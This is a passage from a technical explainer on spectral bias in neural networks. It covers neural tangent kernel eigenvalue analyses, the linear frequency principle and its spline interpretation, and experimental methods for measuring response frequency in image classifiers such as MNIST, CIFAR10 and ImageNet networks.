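where wⱼ·x is a weighted sum of the inputs. The factor 1/√m keeps the initial output at a moderate size, because m random terms partly cancel and their sum grows only as √m. It also means that a small change in one weight changes the output by only about 1/√m as much. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to this sensitivity, so a typical weight moves by about 1/√m in the whole of training. But all m neurons move together, and their combined effect on the output is about m × (1/√m) × (1/√m) = 1. With a million neurons, each weight moves by about a thousandth, and the network can still go from a random output to a perfect fit.

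When the weights move so little, a straight-line approximation around their starting values θ₀ is very accurate:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

Here θ is the list of all the weights, and ∇f lists how sensitive the output is to each one. The approximation is linear in the weights but not in the input x, so the network can still fit complicated curves. Theorists call training under these conditions the lazy regime.

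### From weights to residuals

Let u(x) be the residual at input x, and take half the sum of squared residuals as the loss. With very small steps, gradient descent moves the weights at the rate

dθ/dt = −Σ u(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ).

The output at x then changes at the rate ∇f(x)·dθ/dt. The target does not change during training, so the residual changes at the same rate:

du(x)/dt = −Σ K(x, xᵢ) u(xᵢ), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′).

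The function K is the neural tangent kernel. It says how far a training step on x′ changes the output at x, and it is large when the same weights matter at both inputs. In an ordinary network K changes during training. As the width goes to infinity K stays fixed, and it no longer depends on which random weights the network happened to start with, only on the distribution they came from. If u now stands for the list of residuals at the n training points, and K for the n × n table of kernel values between them, the equation is simply

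du/dt = −Ku.

Two training points are enough to show how the solution works. Suppose that K is 1 between each point and itself and 0.9 between the two points. If both residuals are 1, each shrinks at the rate 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. If they are 1 and −1, each shrinks at the rate 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. In both cases the residuals shrink in proportion, so the rate stays the same, and after one unit of time 15 per cent of the error remains in the first case and 90 per cent in the second. Any other pair of residuals is a mixture of these two patterns. Neighbouring inputs usually have a high K between them because nearly the same neurons respond to both. Training therefore removes errors that neighbours share much faster than errors that alternate from one neighbour to the next, which are high-frequency errors.

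With n points there are n such patterns v₁, …, vₙ, called eigenfunctions (or eigenvectors, when they are lists of numbers). Each satisfies Kvᵢ = λᵢvᵢ, where the number λᵢ is its eigenvalue. If cᵢ is the amount of pattern i in the initial residual, then

u(t) = Σ cᵢ exp(−λᵢt) vᵢ.

A pattern shrinks to 5 per cent of its initial size in a time of about 3/λᵢ. The eigenfunctions and eigenvalues of K therefore determine which parts of a target a very wide network learns first.

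### Evenly spread inputs on a circle

This is easiest when the inputs are evenly spread around a circle. The initial weights have no preferred direction, so K depends only on the angle between two inputs. Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, studied a two-layer ReLU network in which only the first layer learns. For two inputs an angle θ apart, its kernel is

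K(θ) = (1 + cos θ)(π − |θ|) / (4π),

which falls from ½ for identical inputs to zero for opposite ones.

Take a residual of the form cos(kφ). The equation for du/dt multiplies it by the kernel and adds up the result around the circle. For an input at angle θ, let ψ be the angle from there to another input. The residual at the other input is

cos(k(θ + ψ)) = cos(kθ)cos(kψ) − sin(kθ)sin(kψ).

The kernel is the same at ψ and −ψ, so the sine term cancels in the sum. This leaves cos(kθ) multiplied by the sum of K(ψ)cos(kψ), which does not depend on θ. The kernel only rescales the wave, so the wave is an eigenfunction and the sum is its eigenvalue. The same argument works for sines. The eigenvalues are therefore the kernel's Fourier coefficients. This kernel has a corner at θ = 0, so its coefficients fall as 1/k², like those of a ReLU neuron.

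If the rates fell exactly as 1/k², frequency 10 would take 100 times as long to learn as frequency 1. Basri and colleagues calculate exact eigenvalues proportional to 1 + π²/8 for k = 1, to 1/k² for odd k from 3 upwards, and to (k² + 1)/(k² − 1)² for even k. The table gives the learning times these eigenvalues imply, relative to frequency 1.

| Frequency | Time under a pure k² rule | Time from the exact eigenvalues |
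|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 20 |
| 5 | 25 | 56 |
| 10 | 100 | 217 |
| 30 | 900 | 2,004 |

The network learns frequency 1 faster than the rule predicts, which raises the ratios of all later learning times to that of frequency 1. The rule works well from frequency 3 onwards, and frequency 30 takes 100 times as long to learn as frequency 3.

In 2019, Basri and colleagues trained networks on single waves sampled at 1,001 points and counted the steps until the error fell to 5 per cent of its initial value. For a two-layer network with 4,000 neurons, the number of steps grew as k^1.94, where k is the wave's frequency. A network with five hidden layers of 256 neurons gave the same exponent, and a ten-layer network with shortcut connections between its layers gave 2.11. This agreement with the theory is impressive because the deep networks are far from the idealised model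 and all their layers were learning, although the targets were still pure waves on a circle.

### Frequencies learned out of order

Basri and colleagues also prove that without the biases b, a two-layer ReLU network on a circle cannot represent any odd frequency above 1. ReLU(z) equals z/2 + |z|/2, so a sum of neurons without biases is a linear function plus a function that takes the same value at opposite points of the circle. The wave cos(3θ) is not linear and takes opposite values at opposite points, so no choice of weights produces it. Such a network can learn frequency 4 but not frequency 3. With biases, it learns odd and even frequencies at similar rates. The result exposes a gap in several earlier theorems about wide networks, which left out biases on the grounds that they made no difference.

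*Machine Learning from a Continuous Viewpoint* (2019) gives another exception. It analyses a kernel whose eigenvalues decrease only above a certain frequency, and includes an example in which frequency 5 converges before frequency 1. In the lazy regime, whether low frequencies are learned first therefore depends on the kernel's eigenvalues. This order holds for the common kernels, but one has to check it for each kernel.

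### Spheres and the cost of dimension

With more than two input coordinates, the circle becomes a sphere, and spherical harmonics replace sines and cosines. A spherical harmonic of degree k is a pattern on the sphere that comes from a polynomial of degree k. On a globe, a pattern of degree 1 is positive in one hemisphere and negative in the other, and higher degrees divide the surface into more and smaller patches. If the inputs are evenly spread, K again depends only on the angle between two points, and the Funk–Hecke theorem shows that the spherical harmonics are its eigenfunctions.

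In higher dimensions, the learning rate falls faster as frequency increases. For a sphere in a space of d coordinates, Basri and colleagues found numerically that learning time grows roughly as k^d when the frequency k is large. The circle has d = 2 and the ordinary sphere d = 3, so learning frequency 100 takes 100 times as long as learning frequency 10 on the circle, and 1,000 times as long on the sphere. With ten coordinates, the same tenfold increase in frequency would take ten billion times as long. Experiments on the ordinary sphere gave exponents of 2.87 for a two-layer network with biases and 3.13 for a deep network.

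The exponent seems to depend on the dimension of the surface on which the data lie. In the tests of the deep network with shortcuts, the data lay on a circle at a random angle in a 30-dimensional space, and the exponent was still about 2.

The k^d rule assumes that k is much larger than d, so it is of little use for a picture with 784 pixels. *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2019) also treats the opposite case. For two-layer ReLU networks without biases, it bounds the eigenvalue for even degrees below by a constant times k^−d when k is much larger than d, and by a constant times d^−(k−1) when d is much larger than k. The second bound appears to be too high by a factor of about d. The eigenvalues, each counted once for every independent pattern that shares it, must add up to K(x, x), which is 1.5 for this kernel. About d^k/k! independent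 patterns have degree k, so the eigenvalue they share cannot exceed about 1.5 × k!/d^k.

This correction does not change the ratios between degrees, since each extra degree still slows learning by a factor of roughly d. With 784 coordinates, a very wide network would learn patterns of degree 2 hundreds of times more slowly than patterns of degree 1, and patterns of degree 4 hundreds of thousands of times more slowly than those of degree 2. It would also have too little data. Cao and colleagues point out that a network cannot learn more than about n independent components from n examples. MNIST has 60,000 training pictures, but 784 coordinates give 307,719 independent patterns of degree 2. This is one form of the curse of dimensionality. Real pictures, however, are far from evenly spread over a sphere, so other patterns take the place of spherical harmonics.

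Cao and colleagues also prove that a network too narrow to fit all the data can still learn the components with large eigenvalues, and that components with smaller eigenvalues need more neurons, more examples and more time. In their experiments, a network with 4,096 hidden neurons learned a mixture of components of degrees 1, 2 and 4 from 1,000 points on a sphere in ten dimensions. It learned them in that order, even when the higher-degree components had larger amplitudes.

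### Unevenly spread inputs

Real data cluster. Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, divided the circle into regions and let the density p of the training points differ from one region to the next. The eigenfunctions f of the kernel then satisfy

f″(x) = −(p(x)/(πλ)) f(x).

The same equation describes a vibrating string that is heavier in some places than in others. The string's waves are more tightly packed where it is heavier, just as the eigenfunctions oscillate faster where the data are denser. Within each region, an eigenfunction is a pure wave with a frequency proportional to √p, so it oscillates twice as fast where the data are four times as dense.

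A single sine wave is therefore no longer an eigenfunction, and the network learns it faster in some places than in others. Basri and colleagues prove that learning a wave of frequency k takes time proportional to k²/p*, up to logarithmic factors, where p* is the lowest density anywhere on the circle. In an experiment with three regions whose densities were in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, the learning speeds were in the ratio 1 : 1.96 : 3.89. For higher dimensions, they conjecture the corresponding rule, k^d/p*, but do not prove it. Their tests on the ordinary sphere gave smaller differences than this rule predicts. When one hemisphere was four times as dense as the other, the network learned the denser one 2.99 times as fast. They attribute the shortfall to the sensitivity of these experiments to sampling.

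The rule that networks learn low frequencies first now holds only among regions of equal density. A wave of frequency 2k in a region of density 4p takes as long to learn as a wave of frequency k in a region of density p, because (2k)²/4p = k²/p. This matters for early stopping, or ending training before the network fits the noise in the data. In one example, the network needed 40 passes through the data to fit a slow wave in a region where points were sparse. By then it had fitted most of a fast wave in a region where points were dense. If the fast wave had been noise, no single stopping time would have suited both regions.

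*Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* (2022) proves that very wide networks also have the broad tendency to learn lower frequencies faster when the data is non-uniform. Cao and colleagues tried three uneven distributions in ten dimensions, including a mixture of three clusters. The network still learned the lower degrees relatively faster, although spherical harmonics were no longer the exact eigenfunctions.

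### A model for any set of samples

The formulas for circles and spheres describe the limit of infinitely many training points. For an arbitrary finite sample, the eigenfunctions of K rarely have a formula at all. The linear frequency principle model avoids the problem by following the Fourier transform of the residual. Zhang, Xu and colleagues, in *Explicitizing an Implicit Bias of the Frequency Principle in Two-layer Neural Networks*, proposed it in 2019 for wide two-layer ReLU networks, and Luo, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *On the exact computation of linear frequency principle dynamics and its generalization*, gave a more rigorous derivation. For a network with d inputs, the model is

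dû(ξ)/dt = −γ(ξ) ûₛ(ξ), where γ(ξ) = A/‖ξ‖^(d+3) + B/‖ξ‖^(d+1).

Here ‖ξ‖ is the overall size of the frequency ξ. On the left, û is the transform of the residual at all possible inputs. On the right, ûₛ is the transform of the residual at the training points only:

ûₛ(ξ) = (1/n) Σ u(xᵢ) exp(−i2πξ·xᵢ).

The constants A and B depend on the initial weights. In the 2019 version, A is the average of ‖w‖² + a² over the neurons, and B is 4π² times the average of ‖w‖²a².

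A network with one input shows where the two powers come from. Each neuron can be written as aσ(w(x − c)), a ramp that starts at position c. Changing a or w makes the ramp steeper or shallower, which adds another ramp to the output, and the spectrum of a ramp falls as 1/ξ². Changing c slides the ramp sideways, which raises or lowers its sloped part by a constant and so adds a step, whose spectrum falls as 1/ξ. The learning rate is proportional to the square of the spectrum, because the spectrum limits both how strongly an error at frequency ξ changes a parameter and how much that change affects the output at ξ. The slopes therefore contribute a rate that falls as 1/ξ⁴, and the positions contribute one that falls as 1/ξ². With d inputs, each neuron contains only waves that travel in its own direction, and the neurons have to cover a sphere of directions whose area at frequency ξ grows as ‖ξ‖^(d−1).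 Dividing by this area gives the powers d + 3 and d + 1. With tanh in place of ReLU, the rates fall exponentially.

ûₛ connects the frequencies, although the model looks as if each evolves separately. Suppose the training points are 0.1 apart. Waves with 1 and 11 cycles per unit then coincide at every point, so ûₛ is the same at both frequencies. Training adds both waves to the output in proportion to γ. If the 1/ξ² term dominates, the output gains 121 times as much of the slow wave as of the fast one, and if the 1/ξ⁴ term dominates, 14,641 times as much. The network thus fills the gaps between its training points almost entirely with the slow wave. *Linear Frequency Principle Model to Understand the Absence of Overfitting* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this with heat diffusion, in which fast variations disappear first.

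### Why the trained network is a spline

The model also predicts the function that the network computes when training ends. Among all functions h that pass through the training points, it is the one that minimises

∫ |ĥ(ξ) − ĥ₀(ξ)|² / γ(ξ) dξ,

where h₀ is the network's initial output. The penalty for adding a frequency is the reciprocal of its learning rate, so frequencies that the network learns slowly are expensive.

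The proof is a version of Pythagoras' theorem. Adding up the model's equation over all of training shows that the total change in the output, ĥ − ĥ₀, is a sum of terms of the form cᵢγ(ξ)exp(−i2πξ·xᵢ), one for each training point. Any other function that fits the data equals h + v, where v is zero at every training point. The penalty for h + v is the sum of the penalty for h, the penalty for v alone, and a cross term. In the cross term, the γ in the numerator cancels the γ in the denominator, which leaves a sum of the values of v at the training points, each multiplied by its cᵢ. These values are all zero, so the penalty for h + v exceeds the penalty for h by exactly the penalty for v.

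Differentiating a function multiplies its Fourier transform by a constant times ξ. When the network has one input and its initial output is zero, this shows what the penalty measures. If the 1/ξ² term in γ dominates, the penalty is proportional to ∫ξ²|ĥ|²dξ, so minimising it is the same as minimising the total squared slope, ∫(h′)²dx. The solution is a linear spline, which joins neighbouring training points with straight lines. If the 1/ξ⁴ term dominates, the network minimises the total squared curvature, ∫(h″)²dx, and the solution is a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces.

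In general both terms matter, and the penalty is ξ⁴/(A + Bξ²). It behaves like the cubic penalty well below a crossover frequency of √(A/B), which depends on the sizes of the initial weights, and like the linear penalty well above it. In the 2019 experiments, Zhang and colleagues fitted 12 points with networks whose initial output was exactly zero. In one test they drew the a's between −0.1 and 0.1 and the w's between −0.25 and 0.25, which puts the crossover at about 3 cycles per unit, and the network produced a smooth curve. In another they drew both between −2 and 2, which puts the crossover at about 0.2 cycles per unit, and the network produced something close to straight lines between the points. The model's predicted curve was already close to the network's with 500 neurons, and the two almost coincided with 16,000.

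This is a much stronger test than checking the order in which frequencies converge, because the model has to get the whole curve right between the training points. The model also passed with two inputs, on a problem with four training points and a network of 160,000 neurons. The penalty is harder to picture in higher dimensions. With two inputs, for example, the 1/‖ξ‖^(d+1) term corresponds to a derivative of order 1.5.

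Xu and colleagues describe a related minimisation problem in which the penalty grows as ‖ξ‖^α at high frequencies. If α is less than d, the solution matches the training values at the training points and is zero everywhere else, so it does not generalise to new inputs. If α is greater than d, the solution has some smoothness. The ReLU network's powers, d + 1 and d + 3, are greater than d in every dimension, and its minimisation problem leads to a bound on the error at new inputs.

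### The price of exactness

The proofs apply only to networks far wider than anyone trains. The theorem that Basri and colleagues relied on in 2019 requires a width on the order of n⁷ for n training points, and other factors increase it further. For their 1,001 points, that is about 10²¹ neurons, but they used 4,000. Their 2020 theorem for deep networks requires n²⁴. The predictions also hold for much smaller networks, which suggests that these requirements come largely from the methods of proof, but the theorems do not cover the networks in the experiments.

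The kernel must also stay fixed. Its eigenfunctions depend on the initial weights and the inputs but not on the labels, so a network in the lazy regime cannot develop internal features that suit its task. Basri and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that researchers had found fixed kernels to perform somewhat worse than ordinary networks.

The general theory extends to deep networks more easily than the explicit formulas do. *Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks* (2022) proves that wide networks with fully connected, convolutional or residual layers learn the leading eigenfunctions of their kernels first, at new inputs as well as at the training points. But in that paper "spectral bias" means a preference for eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues, whether or not they are low-frequency. Basri and colleagues computed the eigenvalues for deep fully connected networks on a circle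 and found the usual k² rule at high frequencies, but a weaker preference for lower frequencies within the low range, so these networks should learn frequencies 6 to 10 almost as fast as frequencies 1 to 5.

The two-power formula for γ applies only to two-layer networks and requires biases of a particular scale. Luo and colleagues assume that the initial biases have a standard deviation much larger than 1. This scatters the kinks over a wide range of positions, so the products of waves with different frequencies cancel when averaged over those positions. Without this cancellation, the residual at one frequency would directly drive the output at others. Xu and colleagues report that in practice the biases only need to be about as large as the larger of the input and output weights. With two or more inputs, the formula also leaves out a term that comes from the rotation of the neurons' directions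 during training. Luo and colleagues drop this term because it is too complicated to analyse and the predictions are accurate without it.

The eigenfunctions give exact learning rates and the frequencies in general do not, but Xu and colleagues argue that eigenfunctions are hard to interpret. In a finite network the kernel changes during training, so its eigenfunctions change too, and it is hard to say what kind of component the network is learning faster. Frequencies stay the same throughout training and mean the same thing for every network and data set. Researchers can also measure them from a network's outputs without knowing its kernel.

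This is a good argument for using frequencies to describe what a network has learned, but a weaker one for using them to explain the order in which it learns, because in the lazy regime the error's components along the eigenfunctions shrink independently of one another. The eigenfunctions are sine waves on an evenly sampled circle, but when the sampling is uneven, a single sine wave mixes eigenfunctions whose components training removes at different rates.

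## Measuring frequency on real images

The experiments on curves, circles and spheres used targets whose frequencies the experimenters had chosen. An image classifier's target is a function from pictures to labels, and nobody knows its spectrum in advance or can compute all of it. A frequency for MNIST is a list of 784 numbers, one per pixel. As Xu and colleagues point out in their overview, trying only two values for each number means evaluating the transform at 2^784 frequencies, or about 10^236. CIFAR10 has even more inputs, 3,072, because its pictures have 32 by 32 pixels in three colours.

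Computing the transform at a single frequency, however, takes little work. For n pictures xᵢ with labels yᵢ, where yᵢ is 1 if the picture shows, for example, a three and 0 otherwise, the transform at frequency k is the average of the n terms yᵢ exp(−i2πk·xᵢ). Replacing the labels with the network's outputs gives the network's transform at k. The difficulty is deciding which of the 10^236 frequencies to look at, or how to combine them without computing each one. This is still a problem for large models. *Spectral methods* (Belis, Bowles and colleagues, 2026) describes the Fourier space of such models as often accessible only indirectly.

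### Projection onto one direction

In 2019 Xu and colleagues looked only at frequencies of the form kp, where p is a fixed unit vector of 784 numbers. They chose p to be the first principal component of the pictures, the direction along which the pictures differ most from one another. Since kp·x = k(p·x), each picture x enters the formula only through p·x, its position along that direction. This reduces the transform to one dimension, so they could follow the relative error at each frequency during training, as they had for sin(x) + sin(3x) + sin(5x).

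Xu and colleagues did this for one of the ten outputs of each of two networks. The MNIST network had hidden layers of 400 and 200 tanh neurons and reached 96.3 per cent accuracy on test pictures. The CIFAR10 network had two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture, followed by several fully connected layers. It reached 98 per cent accuracy on its training pictures but only 72 per cent on test pictures. Both networks used cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, which penalises a network for giving the correct class a low probability. In both data sets, the target's low frequencies had the largest amplitudes, and the network fitted them first. They report similar behaviour for other outputs and other directions.

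They also concede that the demonstration is insufficient, because nobody can check every direction that might matter. The projection discards any differences between pictures at the same position on the line. Suppose that 30 of the 100 pictures at some position are threes. A network that outputs 0.3 for all 100 contributes the same amount to the transform as the correct labels do, although its outputs don't distinguish the threes from the other pictures. A small error in the projected transform therefore shows only that the network has the right average at each position, not that it classifies the pictures correctly.

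### Smoothing the labels

The second method of Xu and colleagues covers all directions at once, at the price of sorting frequencies into just two groups. It relies on the fact that averaging a function over neighbouring inputs removes its fast waves and keeps its slow ones. For each picture they compute a weighted average of the labels of all training pictures,

yᵢ(low) = Σⱼ yⱼ Gᵢⱼ / Σⱼ Gᵢⱼ, where Gᵢⱼ = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/(2δ)),

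so that nearby pictures count most. A larger δ means a wider average and a lower cut-off frequency. The high-frequency part is whatever is left, yᵢ − yᵢ(low). The experimenters split the network's outputs in the same way and calculate a relative error for each part:

e(low) = √( Σ |yᵢ(low) − hᵢ(low)|² / Σ |yᵢ(low)|² ),

and likewise for e(high). They train the network on the original labels as usual and use the smoothed ones only for measurement. They state in advance what would count against spectral bias, namely that e(low) fails to stay below e(high) as δ varies.

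In this test, the low-frequency error fell much faster than the high-frequency error in three networks: a tanh network trained on MNIST with squared error, and a small convolutional network and VGG16, both trained on CIFAR10 with cross-entropy. VGG16, a standard image network with 16 layers of weights, was much closer than the other two to what people used in practice at the time.

Another test used the same smoothed labels. If a network learns slow waves first, its output should approach the smoothed labels early in training, then move away from them as it learns the fast waves. The turning point should also come sooner with heavier smoothing, because the network has less to learn before reaching it. Xu and colleagues found both effects in the MNIST network, a small convolutional network and VGG16. They also checked, on an artificial curve, that a learner fitting fast waves first behaves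 differently.

If a neatly written three has 90 per cent of its total weight G on itself and other threes, the low-frequency part of its label is 0.9 and the high-frequency part is 0.1. For a sloppy three surrounded by eights, the figures might be 0.1 and 0.9. The high-frequency part of the target is therefore concentrated in pictures that resemble another class. Any learner that gets typical pictures right before odd ones would pass the test, whether or not waves are the best way to describe what it is doing.

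The method also averages over directions, giving more weight to those where the target is strong. If a few directions hold 99 per cent of the low-frequency power in the labels, a network that fits these perfectly and outputs zero in all the others has a low-frequency error of √0.01, or 0.1. The order of learning in the remaining directions could be the reverse of what is expected, with little effect on the result.

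Kiessling and Thor (2022), in *A Computable Definition of the Spectral Bias*, refined the idea into a single number. They start from the variance of the residual divided by the variance of the target and split it into a part E(low) from frequencies below a cut-off and a part E(high) from those above it. Then

SB = (E(high) − E(low)) / (E(high) + E(low)).

The cut-off is chosen so that low and high frequencies each hold half of the target's variance. This is sensible because a network that outputs a constant then has equal errors on both sides and scores 0, so a positive score means that the network has fitted the low frequencies better. A score of 0.8 means that high frequencies account for 90 per cent of the remaining error.

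For a one-dimensional target with a wide range of frequencies, the score stayed at about 0.7 throughout training. For a network that learned the colours of a photograph from the positions of its pixels, the score rose above 0.8. Kiessling and Thor also compared networks of 1,024 neurons arranged in one, two, four or eight layers. The deeper networks had higher scores but smaller overall errors, and they conclude that depth improved the fit at high frequencies too. A network with a larger "spectral bias" on this scale can therefore be better at high frequencies, as long as it improves even more at low ones.

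Kiessling and Thor tested their definition on problems with one or two inputs, not on an image classifier. Their second method sums over all pairs of examples, which for MNIST takes about 784 × 60,000², or 3 × 10¹², operations, a feasible number. But the formula also divides by the probability density of the data at each example, which is easy to estimate with one input. Nobody knows this density for handwritten digits in 784 dimensions. They acknowledge that relying on it is a weakness when the distribution is complicated.

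### Planting a wave in the labels

If the frequencies of the real labels are unknown, an experimenter can add a wave whose frequency is known and see when the network learns it. Rahaman and colleagues did this in 2019 with two classes of MNIST digits. They labelled the classes 0 and 1 and trained a six-layer ReLU network on

label + β sin(k‖x‖),

where ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel brightnesses. The amplitude β and the frequency k were theirs to choose. They then measured the network's error on separate pictures with clean labels.

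When the added wave was slow, the network learned it together with the digits, and a larger amplitude raised the lowest clean error. When the wave was fast, the clean error fell early in training and rose later, as the network began to fit the wave. The amplitude of a fast wave made little difference to the lowest clean error. Spectral bias predicts these results if the division into digits is mostly a low-frequency function.

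"Fast" is relative here. The brightnesses lie between 0 and 1, so ‖x‖ ranges from 0 for an entirely black picture to √784 = 28 for an entirely white one. Over that range, the wave completes little more than two cycles at k = 0.5, which Rahaman and colleagues count as a high frequency. The wave also has the same value for any two pictures with the same ‖x‖, however different they look. Rahaman and colleagues chose it because it oscillates in every direction from the origin, and they report the same main trends for waves along the principal axes of the data.

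Xu and colleagues object that the added noise contaminates the training data. This is fair, since the experiment shows how a network treats an artificial wave and only indirectly how it treats the real labels. The filtering method complements the experiment because it leaves the labels unchanged, but its weakness is that it has to define their high-frequency part by smoothing.

In a second experiment, Rahaman and colleagues used the eigenfunctions of a Gaussian kernel, ranked by eigenvalue, as a stand-in for frequency. This kernel is a similarity measure that decreases with the distance between two pictures. It is fixed and was chosen for the measurement, so it is not the network's neural tangent kernel. Its eigenfunctions resemble sine waves that oscillate faster further down the ranking, so the rank n can serve as a rough frequency. The noise was a mixture of all N eigenfunctions with weights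 of (n/N)², which made it strongest at the high-frequency end. After about 200 training steps, the network's spectrum matched that of the clean labels and its error against them was lowest, and it then learned the noise.

This describes the labels much more fully than a single wave does, since the N eigenfunctions can represent any set of labels on N pictures. Its weak point is that a high rank does not show whether a pattern oscillates slowly or lies along a direction in which the pictures vary a lot.

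Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, extended the noise experiment to all ten classes of CIFAR10 and to much stronger networks. A label there is a list of ten probabilities, so instead of adding a wave they let it control how much probability moves from the correct class to the others. For a picture X the share is

S(X) = α(1 + sin(2πf(‖X‖ − average ‖X‖))),

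which they take away from the correct class and spread evenly over all ten. With S = 0.5, for example, the correct class gets 0.55 and each of the others 0.05. To see whether a network has learned the wave, they subtract its loss on validation pictures with wavy labels from its loss on the same pictures with clean labels. The difference is negative while the network knows the classes but not the wave. Its lowest value during training is their measure. If a network picks up the wave almost at once, the difference never falls far, and if the network resists the wave, it falls a long way.

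They trained six convolutional networks using waves with frequencies f between 0 and 0.1. All six showed spectral bias, fitting sufficiently slow waves almost immediately and never learning sufficiently fast ones in 250 passes through the data. The limits were fairly sharp. Three of the networks failed to fit a wave with f = 0.04, which completes one cycle whenever ‖X‖ changes by 25. Wider networks of the same type learned f = 0.039 more readily, and weight decay delayed the learning of fast waves.

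### Paths between pictures

Planted noise has practical drawbacks as well. Every measurement requires a newly trained network, and because the method alters the training labels, it cannot easily show how other changes to the training data affect frequency. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues therefore added a method that works on any finished network. They take two validation pictures X₀ and X₁, blend them in varying proportions,

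X(λ) = λX₁ + (1 − λ)X₀ for λ between 0 and 1,

and record the network's ten (or thousand) output probabilities along the way. A typical path has 50 to 100 blended pictures. A one-dimensional Fourier transform of each probability along the path gives a spectrum, and after averaging over the classes they report the fraction of the total amplitude that lies above a frequency of 0.05, or one cycle every 20 pictures. They checked the measure on known functions by computing it for the wavy labels themselves, and it rose with f as it should.

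Some paths join two pictures of the same class, such as two cats, and others join pictures of different classes.

| | CIFAR10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 6 convolutional | 10 already trained: 3 ResNets, 5 transformers, 2 CoAtNets |
| Accuracy on test pictures (per cent) | 89.4 to 95.8 | 64.3 to 81.7 |
| Paths within a class | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| Paths between classes | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Distance between neighbouring pictures on a path | 1 | 7 |

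(ResNets are convolutional networks with shortcut connections. Transformers compare all parts of a picture with one another, and CoAtNets combine the two designs.)

On CIFAR10, the high-frequency fraction rose during training on paths between classes and fell on paths within a class. Among the six networks Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared, the more accurate ones had a wider gap, with higher frequencies between classes and lower frequencies within them. More training data also widened the gap. So did data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training pictures, and self-distillation, in which a second network of the same design learns from the first one's predictions. Mixup, a kind of augmentation that trains on blends of two pictures, widened the gap and raised accuracy when mild, but narrowed the gap and lowered accuracy when strong. This is a useful check on the link between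 the gap and accuracy, because the two moved together in both directions.

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues conclude that changes that improve accuracy on CIFAR10 tend to raise the frequency of the learned function overall but lower it in the vicinity of examples from each class. "Vicinity" is loose here, because the paths run between validation images that may be far apart. For example, the midpoint between two photographs of cats is a double exposure that resembles neither.

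The ImageNet results are less consistent. The gap widened during training in all ten networks, but the fraction within classes fell in some, such as the ResNets, and rose in others, such as the CoAtNets. One of the CoAtNets tied for the highest accuracy of the ten, so a good classifier need not become smoother within its classes. In most of the networks, classes with more varied images had higher frequencies, which is plausible because a varied class needs a more complicated rule. The CoAtNets were the exception, and Fridovich-Keil and colleagues leave the reason as an open question.

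The falling frequencies within classes can be reconciled with the rule that networks learn low frequencies before high ones if the correct answer is "cat" all the way from one cat image to another. The target is then constant along the path, so every oscillation in the output is an error. A network that removes these oscillations late in training is correcting high-frequency errors late, which is consistent with the rule. But this interpretation assumes that the blended images in the middle of the path have a correct answer, and no label exists for them.

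Some of the rise between classes may come from growing confidence. A network has to change its answer somewhere between a cat and a truck, and a sudden change contains more high frequencies than a gradual one. Networks calculate a score for each class and convert the scores into probabilities. Multiplying all the scores by 10 makes the probabilities change more abruptly at the boundary and stay flatter on both sides, without changing any classification. The fraction above 0.05 can't show how much of the gap comes from this effect.

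Fridovich-Keil and colleagues also acknowledge that the measure is coarse, that it covers only certain straight lines, and that many of the blended pictures look like nothing in the data. Its great advantage over the earlier tests is that it can be applied to a large network that somebody else has trained. The correlation with accuracy is suggestive, but six networks and a handful of training changes are too few to settle whether frequency explains good performance on new data.

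### Larger models since 2021

Few researchers have taken this opportunity. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (Chang, Wang and Sun, 2025) reports the most relevant recent measurement, made on three versions of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions. The researchers tried a measure related to the path method above. It adds up all the changes in the correct class's score along a path and divides the total by the path's length. They then altered the networks in ways that should make their functions simpler. They used smoother activation functions in the two convolutional versions and reduced the scale factors in the normalisation layers of the third, a transformer. The measure stayed between 0.31 and 0.32 at all five settings for the smaller convolutional version, and it showed no consistent trend for the other two versions either.

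Chang and colleagues argue that a measure of this kind cannot distinguish a complicated function from a simple one with large outputs. For example, a straight line that climbs from 0 to 4 and a full cycle of a sine wave with amplitude 1 both change by a total of 4. This objection applies less to the Fourier version of the path method, which separates slow changes from fast ones. Nobody seems to have tried that version on CLIP.

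Chang and colleagues instead measured how strongly the score responded when they blended only the coarse parts of two pictures, or only the finest details. As they smoothed the activation function of the smallest version, the ratio of coarse to fine sensitivity rose from 1.59 to 2.42. The trend is clear, but it concerns image frequency, not response frequency.

The same is true of much recent work with "frequency" in its title or abstract. *Beyond Compression* (2026) reviews research on how vision models encode coarse and fine detail. *Balancing Frequencies and Pixels in Flow Matching* (2026) finds that an image generator trained on ImageNet produces images with more coarse structure than real photographs, and links this to spectral bias. *Frequency Regularization* (2025) leaves for future work whether vision transformers have the same spectral bias as convolutional networks. The evidence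 on response frequency in large modern models still comes mainly from the ten ImageNet networks of 2021.

### The directions that the tests leave out

The tests have different weaknesses, so their agreement is informative. Planting noise alters the labels, which filtering avoids. Projection resolves single frequencies but only in one direction, while filtering covers all directions but separates frequencies less sharply. Together, the tests provide good evidence that ordinary image classifiers fit the low-frequency parts of the labels before the high-frequency parts, at least along the directions in which the images vary most.

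They provide little information about the other directions, which are the great majority. In MNIST, for example, the corner pixels are black in almost every picture. A network's output could oscillate wildly as a corner pixel brightened, and no test that uses only MNIST pictures would detect it.

Both tests would also give the same results if networks simply learned the strongest patterns in their data first and those patterns happened to vary slowly. The first principal component is by definition the strongest pattern in the pictures, and the ranking by eigenvalue also favours strong patterns. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) argues for a similar explanation. It analyses very deep networks in a nearly linear regime and finds a bias towards the principal patterns of the data set, with low frequencies as a special case. In one constructed example, the network learns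 frequencies near a chosen value before it learns lower ones. *Position* (2026) suggests that the bias may really be towards patterns that occur often in the training data.

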